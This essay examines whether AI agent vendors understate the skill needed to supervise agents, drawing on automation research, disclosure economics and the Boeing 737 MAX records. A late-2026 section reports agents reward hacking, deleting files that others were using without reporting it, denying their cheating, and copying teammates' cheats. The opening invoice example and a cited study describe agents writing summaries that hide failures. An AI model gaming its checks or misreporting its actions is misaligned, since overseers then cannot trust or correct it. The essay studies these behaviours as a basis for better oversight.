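# Commercial incentives to present AI systems as needing no user training

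## The claim and the skills that supervision requires

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. A company that makes or sells one (the vendor) may offer it as a drop-in product that fits into existing work without user training or reorganisation. The organisation that uses it (the deployer) then needs someone to supervise it, which means noticing its errors, stopping it and fixing what went wrong. Buyers like to hear that this is easy. The question is whether the vendor's interest in a quick sale leads it to understate the skill needed to supervise the agent safely.

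Suppose a worker in a purchasing department gives an agent access to the company's shared files and asks it to match two years of supplier invoices against contracts and clear out any duplicates. The manager's only instruction to the worker is to "check its work". The agent runs for eleven minutes, takes about ninety steps and returns a spreadsheet with a short, confident summary. The worker checks a dozen rows, finds them right and sends the file on. But the agent also deleted a folder that looked like a duplicate and that the legal team was still using. The worker did check the work in the ordinary sense, but could not have found the error that way because the spreadsheet doesn't show the deletion.

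In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object that industry guidelines and on-screen notices tell users to "audit", "review" and "double-check", while the mechanisms users would need to do this are virtually absent.

### Four links in the argument

The suspicion that vendors undersell supervision is really four claims in a row.

1. Vendors gain when buyers expect little training.
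2. That gain shapes what vendors say, or what they build.
3. Supervision takes more skill than vendors tell buyers. Put another way, the actual training need (the preparation users require to supervise safely) exceeds the stated training need (the preparation a vendor tells buyers to expect).
4. The shortfall makes supervision less safe.

Any one of these links can be false while the others hold. Link 1 is the most straightforward, since training costs wages and delays the product's financial return. Supervision also costs money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can add significantly to the cost of deploying an agent and can undermine its main appeal, the ability to work alone.

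Link 2 is much harder to establish, because a vendor with no bad motive would often say the same things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that people may hand work to AI systems because it is convenient, and that measures forcing them to work unaided would run against their own incentives. Light training may therefore reflect what customers want as much as what vendors push. Separating the two explanations requires internal documents like those that surfaced from Boeing's 737 MAX programme.

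Link 3 fails wherever the system's design provides the protection that a user's skill would otherwise provide. If every deletion goes to a recoverable archive, for example, the purchasing worker needs to know much less about deletions. Link 4 fails if training would not have helped anyway, and research on human attention makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

### What "no training needed" runs together

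The phrase can be true of some skills but not others. Operating an agent means connecting a folder and typing a request in plain language, which most office workers can do on the first morning. Getting good results also requires knowing which jobs suit the agent, what background to give it, and when to split a task up. People learn much of this through use, since a vague request tends to produce a visibly poor answer.

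Supervising is harder to pick up, because errors can go unnoticed. The purchasing worker who missed the deleted folder got no sign that anything was wrong, and will probably check the next run the same way. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plant operators, observed that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback about whether that knowledge was effective. On that view, a worker could use an agent fluently for months without gaining supervisory competence, the knowledge and habits a person needs to notice, stop and correct its errors. General courses may not teach this competence either. The *International AI Safety Report* roughly defines "AI literacy" as the competency to use AI tools effectively and beneficially, and someone who writes good prompts but has no idea how to supervise could come close to meeting that definition.

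Supervising an AI system starts with knowing its limits. Agents fail in ways that ordinary office software does not. Mitchell and colleagues list inventing tools, calling real tools with the wrong parameters, and writing reports that conceal a failure. A worker who doesn't know that reports can conceal failures will read the agent's closing summary as a record of what happened.

The supervisor also has to know the subject well enough to judge the output. Our purchasing worker can tell whether an invoice total is right, but perhaps not whether a contract clause permits a price rise. In studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experts also relied on AI too much, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in a new programming language. A course on the product cannot supply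 this knowledge, so the deployer has to choose people who already have it.

Supervision also requires noticing trouble during a run and intervening in time. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, sets three conditions for noticing: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervening also requires that the overseer be capable of acting, which includes having the authority, skill and willingness, and that the action be feasible at that moment. Ninety steps in eleven minutes is about one every seven seconds. Even if the interface displayed the deletion as it happened, few people would have noticed it, and fewer would have stopped it. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may be of little use once an agent has done something irreversible.

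This breakdown matters to the dispute over training because a course can improve only some of its elements. Training helps a person detect and interpret warning signs, but the vendor's interface largely determines which signs appear, and the deployer decides who has the authority and time to halt a run. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) draws on philosophy to set a similar standard, under which an overseer is effective if and only if that person has causal power over the system, epistemic access (roughly, sufficient knowledge of the system and the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An expert who is indifferent, or who is conscientious but has no way to stop the system, does not meet this standard.

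### Why watching a machine is hard

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when an agent marks a valid invoice as a duplicate and the worker deletes it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the system did not flag, as when the agent overlooks an overpayment and the worker, seeing no warning, never looks for one. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias to how people allocate attention. People skip independent checks most readily when their mental load is high.

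Explanations from the system do not reliably reduce over-reliance. According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, they can increase it, and they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Agents often get tasks where checking is not much easier than doing the work. For example, a firm delegates two years of invoices because going through them by hand is slow, but checking the agent's work properly may be nearly as slow.

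Approval fatigue has a simpler mechanism. Many agents use permission prompts, which ask the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. After many routine prompts, the user's attention declines. A user might approve forty obviously safe requests to open a file, then receive a request to delete a folder in the same box with the same button. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both vendors and employers. Vendors can reserve prompts for decisions that need human judgement and group related actions for a single review. Employers can arrange breaks and rotate staff, which vendors cannot do through an interface.

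Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is going on in the system they oversee. In Bainbridge's example, which is still the clearest, operators who controlled a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had that time, and neither has an office worker who returns from a meeting to find a prompt about step 64.

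These problems are the "ironies" of Bainbridge's title. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills fade from disuse, so a formerly experienced person who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Monitoring also suffers because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the consequence, which is that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

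Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If that holds for AI agents sold as drop-in products, the fact that they rarely fail is a poor reason to skip the training.

Bainbridge's argument applies imperfectly to AI agents. Bainbridge wrote about plants and aircraft, some of which a person has to keep stable minute by minute, whereas a worker can usually pause an agent that is sorting invoices and lose nothing. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown. Bainbridge also wrote that a monitor can learn how a process should behave from either special training or special displays, so better design might meet some of the need. Even trained people can't watch a quiet process attentively for more than about half an hour, so alarms will help more with that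 problem than a course.

Mitchell and colleagues argue, more pessimistically, that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires. They acknowledge the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines and autocomplete, but reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. The distinction is fair, but their evidence for the erosion is less settled, since some of it is users' own accounts and some comes from essay writing and other work unlike supervising agents. Direct tests of how many agent errors human reviewers catch are a better guide.

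### How often agents misbehave in late 2026

Agents still cause trouble, though some people expect better-behaved models to make vigilant supervision unnecessary. The best current figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for instance by tampering with whatever scores its work. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes the set-up as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, and reports several results alongside those on Gray Swan's front page.

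| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

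In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared build cache (a store of files that programmers reuse) deleted a 9,100-megabyte item that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This closely resembles the case of the purchasing worker's folder.

The confidence intervals are wide, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Because its researchers wrote the scenarios to reveal cheating, the rates do not reliably predict how often models would cheat in ordinary purchasing work.

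Taken at face value, these rates support the view that better products can stand in for better-trained users. Someone who caught nine in ten of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheats would still miss cheating in about 6% of runs, several times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate with no supervision. But the low rate also recreates Bainbridge's problem, because it is hard to stay suspicious when failures are rare. At 0.8%, a worker who gave the agent ten such tasks a day would see about one bad run every two and a half weeks, after more than a hundred good ones.

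Asking an agent about its behavior is no substitute for checking what it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to read models' reasoning and actions in cybersecurity tests and look for steps outside the rules. All five models cheated without being prompted to, and when asked about it afterwards they said it was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

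Groups of agents are even harder to supervise. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents across six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. So a supervisor who rejects one bad submission may not have contained the problem if other agents can see that submission.

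Evidence from outside the laboratory is less rigorous. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, sorted by a language model. Nobody has verified the reports, and without a count of successful runs, they can't show how often such incidents happen, but they do give some idea of what goes wrong. The most common label is "overeagerness", on 43% of reports, and 17% involve destructive actions. Nearly four in five incidents did negligible or minor damage, while the classifier rated 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

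## Why sellers gain by stating a low training need

In an example with invented figures, a firm is considering an AI agent for 500 users at $30 each a month, or $180,000 a year. Each user needs ten hours of training to supervise the agent safely, and an hour of a user's time costs the firm $60, so training adds $300,000. The firm expects the agent to be worth $400,000 in its first year.

| | Vendor states no training | Vendor states ten hours |
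|---|---|---|
| Fees | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Training the firm expects to pay for | $0 | $300,000 |
| Total expected cost | $180,000 | $480,000 |
| Expected value in the first year | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected gain or loss | $220,000 gain | $80,000 loss |
| Decision | Buys | Refuses |

A vendor can win the sale without claiming that users need no training. Each hour of training costs this firm $30,000, so the firm will buy if the stated need is no more than about seven hours. A vendor that lowers its stated need from ten hours to seven wins the same contract as one that states zero.

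An honest vendor could still get the sale. It could cut its price by a little over $80,000, to less than $17 per user a month. It could persuade the firm to judge the purchase over two years, since the second year brings another $400,000 of value for $180,000 in fees, leaving the firm $140,000 ahead over both years after paying for all the training. Or it could redesign the product so that seven hours of training really are enough. All of these take money or effort, while stating a lower training figure in a sales presentation takes neither on the day.

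### The seller's condition

Understating the training need pays when

extra margin from the sales won > chance of discovery × loss if discovered.

If serving the firm costs the vendor $60,000 a year, the vendor's annual margin on the contract is $120,000. With a 10% chance of discovery, understating the training need pays unless discovery would cost the vendor more than $1.2 million. With a 50% chance, the threshold drops to $240,000, or two years' margin on the contract.

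A firm is less likely to discover that its users needed training than to suffer from the lack of it. For the firm to find out, an untrained user has to miss a serious error, someone has to notice the damage, and the firm has to blame the missing training rather than the software or bad luck. If those steps have chances of 50%, 50% and 40%, the firm has a 10% chance of finding out. In the earlier case of the purchasing worker, the legal team might find its folder gone and never learn that an agent had deleted it.

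Vendors can make the training need seem low without lying. A vendor can truthfully say that employees will be running tasks within minutes, and leave the buyer to assume that supervising those tasks is just as easy. Low estimates can also spread without any vendor calculating that they are profitable. If several vendors sincerely disagree about how much preparation users need, the ones with the lowest estimates will win more contracts and grow. The typical estimate given to buyers then falls, even though every vendor believes its own.

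### Why buyers don't simply assume the worst

Buyers know that vendors want the sale, and in some markets that is enough to make vendors honest. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who may be vague about the number but cannot lie. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If the label gives no number, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number, even with a monopoly and no prospect of dealing with the buyer again.

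Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport it. If communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer treats the missing data as very bad news, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

By this reasoning, a vendor whose AI agent needs two hours of training would announce it to stand apart from the rest. A vendor whose agent needs four hours would then disclose that too, so that buyers don't mistake its agent for one that needs ten. Eventually only the vendor whose agent needs the most training would stay silent, and buyers would infer from its silence that its agent needs the most.

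Training need is harder to check than a number of apples. Grossman's result requires claims that an outsider can check after the sale, and his example of a claim too vague to verify is a doctor's boast to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". "No training needed" is also too vague, because a buyer would have to know which users and tasks the vendor meant, and what share of errors those users should catch. A vendor could make a checkable claim, for instance that office staff with no preparation stopped 90% of harmful deletions in a published test, but would have to run the test first.

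In Grossman's model, buyers also know that the seller has counted the apples. An AI vendor may never have measured how much training its users need, so buyers can infer little from its silence. It may even prefer not to measure, since an unfavourable result would lose it sales if published, and a court could later find it in the vendor's files if withheld.

People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which some players held private information and chose whether to disclose it to other players, the receivers. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told. The informed players' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted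 how much they withheld.

Buyers of AI agents get little feedback that would make them more sceptical. Suppose, again for illustration, that a firm with untrained supervisors has one serious incident every two years on average, and a firm with trained supervisors has one every four. If incidents strike at random, the untrained firm has a 61% chance of avoiding one in a given year, compared with 78% for the trained firm. A manager who began the year thinking it equally likely that the staff were or were not adequately prepared should be only 56% confident that they were after a year without an incident. Three such years would raise that to 68%, and the firm may already have renewed the contract twice.

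Grossman suggests that when buyers can't verify quality, sellers can offer a warranty on something easy to observe. A buyer can't easily inspect how well a car is built but can see that it has broken down, so a seller who refuses a full warranty reveals that the car is poorly built. An AI vendor could likewise promise to pay for any damage its agent does while untrained people supervise it. But Grossman assumes that the chance of breakdown depends only on the seller's quality. Damage from an agent also depends on how closely the deployer watches it, and a deployer with full cover has less reason to watch. Even a vendor with an excellent product can therefore decline to offer the warranty, so buyers can infer much less from a refusal.

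### Why competitors may keep quiet too

A rival could win customers by exposing a vendor that understates the training need. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why rivals sometimes have no reason to do so.

Gabaix and Laibson imagine a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests who never think about extras spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which are assumed to cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns travellers about Hilton's. The travellers believe the warning but still choose Hilton, because they can take the $80 room and avoid the extras at a cost of $10 in inconvenience, for a total of $90. Educating customers therefore makes them less profitable to Hilton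 without bringing them to Transparent, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing". In the basic model, hidden prices can persist when the share of unaware customers exceeds the cost of avoiding the extras divided by their price, which here is 10/20, or half.

Inkjet printers are a real-world example. Over a printer's life, the cartridges cost ten times more than the machine, but according to one finding, only 3% of owners claimed to know the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

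The central mechanism does not carry over to training. Hilton collects the $20 and uses it to fund the cheap room that keeps informed guests loyal. The firm in the purchase example would spend its $300,000 on its own employees' time, and the AI vendor would receive none of it. Without a subsidised price to keep informed buyers from leaving, a rival whose agent needs only three hours of training should be able to say so and win the customer. The mechanism fits better when a vendor sells its own training courses, or charges by usage and earns more when unskilled users rerun tasks.

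Two complications that Gabaix and Laibson add later fit this case much better. The first is that some people may buy nothing, whereas the basic model assumes that every customer buys from someone. A person who overlooks the price of ink may buy a $50 printer when they should have bought none, and a seller who reveals the price leads that person to leave the market. If every agent on sale needs about ten hours of training, the firm in the example responds to an honest warning by buying nothing, and the vendor that gave the warning gains no customer. The second is that buyers who hear about a cost from one seller may think about it only for that seller. A vendor that says "ten hours" then seems to have a difficult product, while its silent rivals seem to have easy ones.

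Competition should therefore reveal the training need when one product clearly requires less training than the others and its seller can prove it. Gabaix and Laibson also expect customers' experience and independent consumer guides to reveal hidden costs over time, though they note that innovation keeps creating new ones.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

A perfectly informed buyer might still skip the training. Suppose that untrained supervision adds $350,000 a year in expected damage, and $250,000 of it falls on the firm's customers and suppliers. The $300,000 of training would be worth paying for if the firm bore all the damage, but it saves the firm only $100,000, so the firm does better without it. The vendor has deceived no one in this case, but vendor and buyer both gain from treating training as unnecessary, at the expense of the firm's customers and suppliers.

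*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result falls much less because human time limits it. As the gap widens, it becomes rational for firms to deploy unverified work, because they keep the gains while the risk spreads across the economy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, which raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Each owner takes that common risk as given. If owners can pay for verification, spending more on it does not always make people better off, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can. Training supervisors presents a similar incentive problem when the deployer pays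 for all of it and receives only part of the benefit.

Liability could remove a seller's incentive to understate the training need. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* examines who should be liable when a product's users injure third parties. If users can afford to pay for the harm, they should be liable themselves, which would give a large bank a good reason to train its staff. If users have limited assets, the most efficient rule in the simplest case makes the manufacturer pay whatever they can't. Under that rule, a vendor selling to small contractors would lose money when it understated the training need.

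### Buyers who want to hear it

Some buyers welcome the understatement. A manager who has argued for buying an AI agent has to get the purchase approved, and a low training figure helps the business case. The training hours may also come out of other departments' budgets rather than the technology budget that covers the fees. Such a manager has little reason to press the vendor for evidence to support the figure.

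Consumer research suggests that people misjudge ease of use before they buy, even when nobody misleads them. *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2006) describes work by the school's researchers Thompson, Hamilton and Rust. When people in a store chose purely on features, 66% preferred the model with the most. In a later study using virtual video players, 56% preferred a simpler model once they had used one. The marketing paper *A Tale of Two Judgments* reports that buyers valued a product's novel controls but then made little use of them. The effect persisted when buyers were paid for accurate valuations and when they briefly owned the product on trial.

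These experiments involved individuals and gadgets, whereas a company can consult its own specialists or run a pilot. But someone who buys a confusing phone has to use it, while the executive who signs for an AI agent may never supervise one. A four-week pilot will show how easy the agent is to operate but little about how hard it is to supervise, because a failure that happens once in two years probably won't occur in that time.

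### Why vendors also want trained users

Vendors have strong reasons to teach customers how to use their products, and the best evidence is a field experiment by a large cloud computing provider in 2011. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* analyses 2,673 customers who signed up during the experiment, 366 of whom received initial guidance on using the service's basic features. It reports that the guidance halved the number who left in the first week. Guided customers also asked 19.55% fewer questions that week, which reduces the provider's support costs, and used the service 46.57% more over eight months. Customers with the least experience of the provider benefited most.

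New users are also prone to give up too early. Billeter, Kalra and Loewenstein (2011), in *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product*, found that people underestimate how quickly they will improve after first trying a product that takes skill. BYU News' *Consumers underpredict their ability to learn new products* adds that the same people had been overconfident before they tried it. A vendor that tells a frustrated beginner the product will soon get easier may be correcting a mistake, and help in the first hours can keep a customer who would otherwise leave.

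However, both findings concern learning to use a product. The cloud provider taught customers to use its basic features, and they used the product more as a result. Learning to supervise AI agents could reduce usage, because a worker who knows how agents fail may run fewer tasks and spend longer checking each one. AI vendors therefore have a clear commercial reason to teach prompting and a much weaker one to teach users to question an agent's work.

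A vendor that states a high training need before the contract is signed can lose the whole sale, but training users afterwards protects the renewal. A vendor can therefore benefit from telling the buyer that little training is needed and then offering users plenty of it. For this reason, the courses and services that AI vendors provide do not by themselves show that vendors state the training need accurately. They do reduce the harm from understating it, provided that employees get time to attend and the material covers supervision.

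Reputation is a more direct check on what vendors say before the sale. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) starts from a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable future sales. An AI vendor that depends on renewals has a lot to lose from a public disaster. But it makes roughly the same claims to every buyer, so its gains from understating training needs also grow with its size. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, each worth $120,000 a year in margin, and 100 of them signed only because of a low training figure. Those 100 bring in $12 million a year. At a 10% chance of discovery, honesty is more profitable only if exposure would cost the vendor over $120 million, a full year's margin from all 1,000 customers. A famous incident might well cost that much, but an obscure one wouldn't.

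Vendors have an incentive to reduce the training need as well as to understate it. In the purchase example, every hour of training that better design makes unnecessary saves the buyer $30,000, and the vendor can capture some of that through a higher price. This is the strongest reason to doubt that low stated needs are generally false, since a vendor that has spent heavily on design will also say, correctly, that its product is easy to supervise. Vendors can also earn money by selling training, which gives them a reason to admit that users need it. Independent training firms have an interest in exaggerating the need.

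### Where understatement should be greatest

If the argument is right, vendors should understate training needs most when training is expensive compared with the product. Ten hours of a user's time at $60 an hour cost $600, while a product priced at $30 a month brings in $360 a year. For a specialist system at $2,000 a month, the same $600 is 2.5% of the annual fees, so a vendor would gain almost nothing by hiding it. Claims of low training need are therefore more suspect for cheap agents sold to large numbers of office workers than for expensive tools sold to a few experts.

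The problem of understated training needs should also be worse where failures are rare, hidden or slow to appear. If an assistant drafts a clumsy email, the user sees the problem at once and trusts the vendor's promises less. An agent that works through shared files can do damage that nobody traces back to it for months. Greater reliability reduces the harm that training could prevent, but it also makes a buyer less likely to discover that the training was inadequate.

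Users tend to complain quickly when an agent is harder to operate than the vendor claimed, but poor supervision can go unnoticed. For the same product, vendors will therefore probably be fairly accurate about the skill needed to get results and say much less about the skill needed to catch errors.

Organisations should be most exposed to understated training needs when one person signs the contract, other departments supply the training hours, and still others supervise the agent. Deployers whose mistakes mainly hurt outsiders should be the least inclined to question a low figure. Understatement should be rarest when buyers keep records of agent errors, demand test results from users like their own, or make the vendor pay for failures. A contract can instead encourage understatement by penalising the seller if users turn out to need more training, as Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines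 did for the 737 MAX.

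## The Boeing 737 MAX records on avoiding simulator training

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and in response software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

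Congress and federal prosecutors then obtained years of Boeing's internal messages, many of them about keeping pilot training short. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and chose what to quote, after an 18-month investigation that collected some 600,000 pages of records. In January 2021 Boeing admitted a shorter set of facts, and agreed not to contradict them, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, which put off a criminal charge in return for payments and reforms.

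### Who decides how much training pilots need

Pilots who already fly one version of an aircraft take "differences training" before they fly another. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades this training from Level A to Level E. Level A can mean reading highlighted pages of a manual, with no test. Level B is for differences that change procedures only slightly, and pilots take a lecture or computer course and then a test, which they can mark themselves on the computer. Level D generally means a session in a full-flight simulator, and Level E requires a simulator or the aircraft itself.

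A pilot can finish a Level B course on a tablet in a few hours, anywhere in the world. Level D training requires the pilot to travel to the airline's simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and the pilot brings in no revenue during that time.

Two parts of the FAA examine a new aircraft. One decides whether it is safe to fly. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), compares it with the previous version and sets the minimum training for pilots at US airlines. The AEG also decides which systems the manufacturer has to describe in manuals and courses. The two groups have different staff and managers, so what a manufacturer tells one does not automatically reach the other.

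### What a simulator requirement would have cost

Boeing began developing the MAX in June 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. That December it signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first US customer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for every MAX delivered if, for any reason, Southwest's pilots could not fly the MAX and the older 737 Next Generation interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also pay the direct cost of training beyond ten hours.

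The committee puts Boeing's exposure at nearly $400 million. That figure appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without them, the penalty would be $280 million, for the 34 aircraft Southwest had received and the 246 it had on firm order. Prosecutors instead used $243.6 million, Boeing's own assessment of what simulator training for the MAX would cost.

A simulator requirement would also have delayed the aircraft's entry into service. In January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. If pilots trained in pairs for three hours and the simulator ran 20 hours a day, American would have needed about 315 days to train them all. Boeing also stood to lose sales, because an airline that had to train its pilots in simulators anyway had less reason to stay with the 737 instead of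 switching to Airbus.

The Southwest contract was in effect a warranty that pilots would need little new training, which in Grossman's theory would signal a good product. But the penalty depended largely on what the FAA required, and the FAA could underestimate what pilots needed. Boeing could therefore avoid paying either by building an aircraft that needed little new training or by keeping the FAA from seeing that it needed more, and its employees did some of both.

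The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, told investigators that they took no part in negotiating the contract and were largely unaware of it. If so, the contract's financial terms influenced them through a goal that the whole programme shared, which was to keep training no higher than Level B. Teal confirmed that this "was a design objective".

### How MCAS removed one training need and created another

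The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. At steep nose-up angles, their thrust tended to push the nose up further. Pilots felt the control column go slack, where the rules required smooth resistance, in a test manoeuvre called a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that no passenger flight should make. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle (the "angle of attack").

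MCAS therefore helped the new aircraft handle like the old one, and while it worked properly, NG pilots had nothing to learn about it. A design like this can genuinely reduce the need for training. But if the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down needlessly. The pilots then had to recognise the problem, trim the aircraft back and switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser. NG pilots had never met this failure, because their aircraft had no MCAS.

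Boeing had early evidence that a mistaken MCAS activation could be hard for pilots to handle. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to one and found the result "catastrophic". In an engineering document from July 2015, Boeing gave about four seconds as a typical reaction time, but noted that a pilot who took over ten could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. It repeated this finding in later versions of the document until 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never told the FAA, because it believed no rule required it to.

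The test gave Boeing a reason to measure how quickly a range of ordinary pilots reacted. One slow response is weak evidence of how many airline pilots would react slowly, but Boeing was going to sell thousands of these aircraft, and a system that is safe when pilots respond in four seconds and fatal when they take ten has to allow for the slower ones.

Boeing also considered a warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. The light appeared in a design memo from November 2012, but Boeing dropped it, and an executive later testified that an existing light covered that function. The proposed light would not have warned pilots of a false activation, but it would have told them that MCAS existed. In May 2014, an employee summarising a meeting wrote that an MCAS failure would be minor if the crew got a warning and major if they did not.

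### Holding the programme to Level B

In May 2013 Teal sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open risks. One was keeping differences training to 16 hours or less at Level B, and the concerns he listed under it included a change to the autopilot that came with MCAS. Seven years later he told investigators he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B.

Later that month, a group of employees discussed what to call MCAS. The writer of one entry in a company database complained that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change, and suggested calling it "revised speed trim" instead, after an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. The group decided to keep using "MCAS" inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. The reason, according to an email summarising the discussion, was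 that "there may be greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. An Authorized Representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf, agreed to the plan.

These employees chose how to describe MCAS based on how the description would affect training costs. Outsiders can usually only suspect that kind of influence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that no senior official attended the meeting, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. The description was therefore accurate, but it made the new function easier to overlook.

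Boeing was already telling customers how much training pilots would need before the FAA had decided. In March 2014 its slides for Ethiopian Airlines promised that training would be "limited to Level B Training only", with a small note that certification was pending. The same month, a senior employee worried that adding some new cockpit alerts could jeopardise the programme's Level B rating, since Boeing had told all its customers to expect nothing higher. On 11 July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that pilots certified on the NG "will not require a simulator course". It left out the caveat, though the AEG would not reach even a provisional decision for another two years. An official at the supplier Rockwell Collins was puzzled and asked the FAA whether it had agreed to this, which it had not.

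That July, Mark Forkner, one of the technical pilots who supplied the AEG with information about the MAX, discussed emergency checklists with a colleague. He wanted to choose the approach with "the least risk to Level B" and to "sell" one technique for trimming the aircraft as a basic skill that pilots would find intuitive. The colleague worried that the technique was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or for those who relied heavily on automation. "Probably true," Forkner replied, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements."

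This exchange comes closest to showing a gap between the stated and the actual training need. Both men suspected that some pilots lacked a skill, and one proposed treating it as something every pilot could do. The messages concern a checklist and don't mention MCAS, but trimming the aircraft is also part of recovering from an MCAS failure.

Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training also affected the aircraft's equipment. The committee found that Boeing left out a synthetic airspeed indicator, a safety feature that would have added cost and might have led to a simulator requirement. A vendor that promises users will need little training can therefore end up with a worse product if it rejects improvements that users would have to learn.

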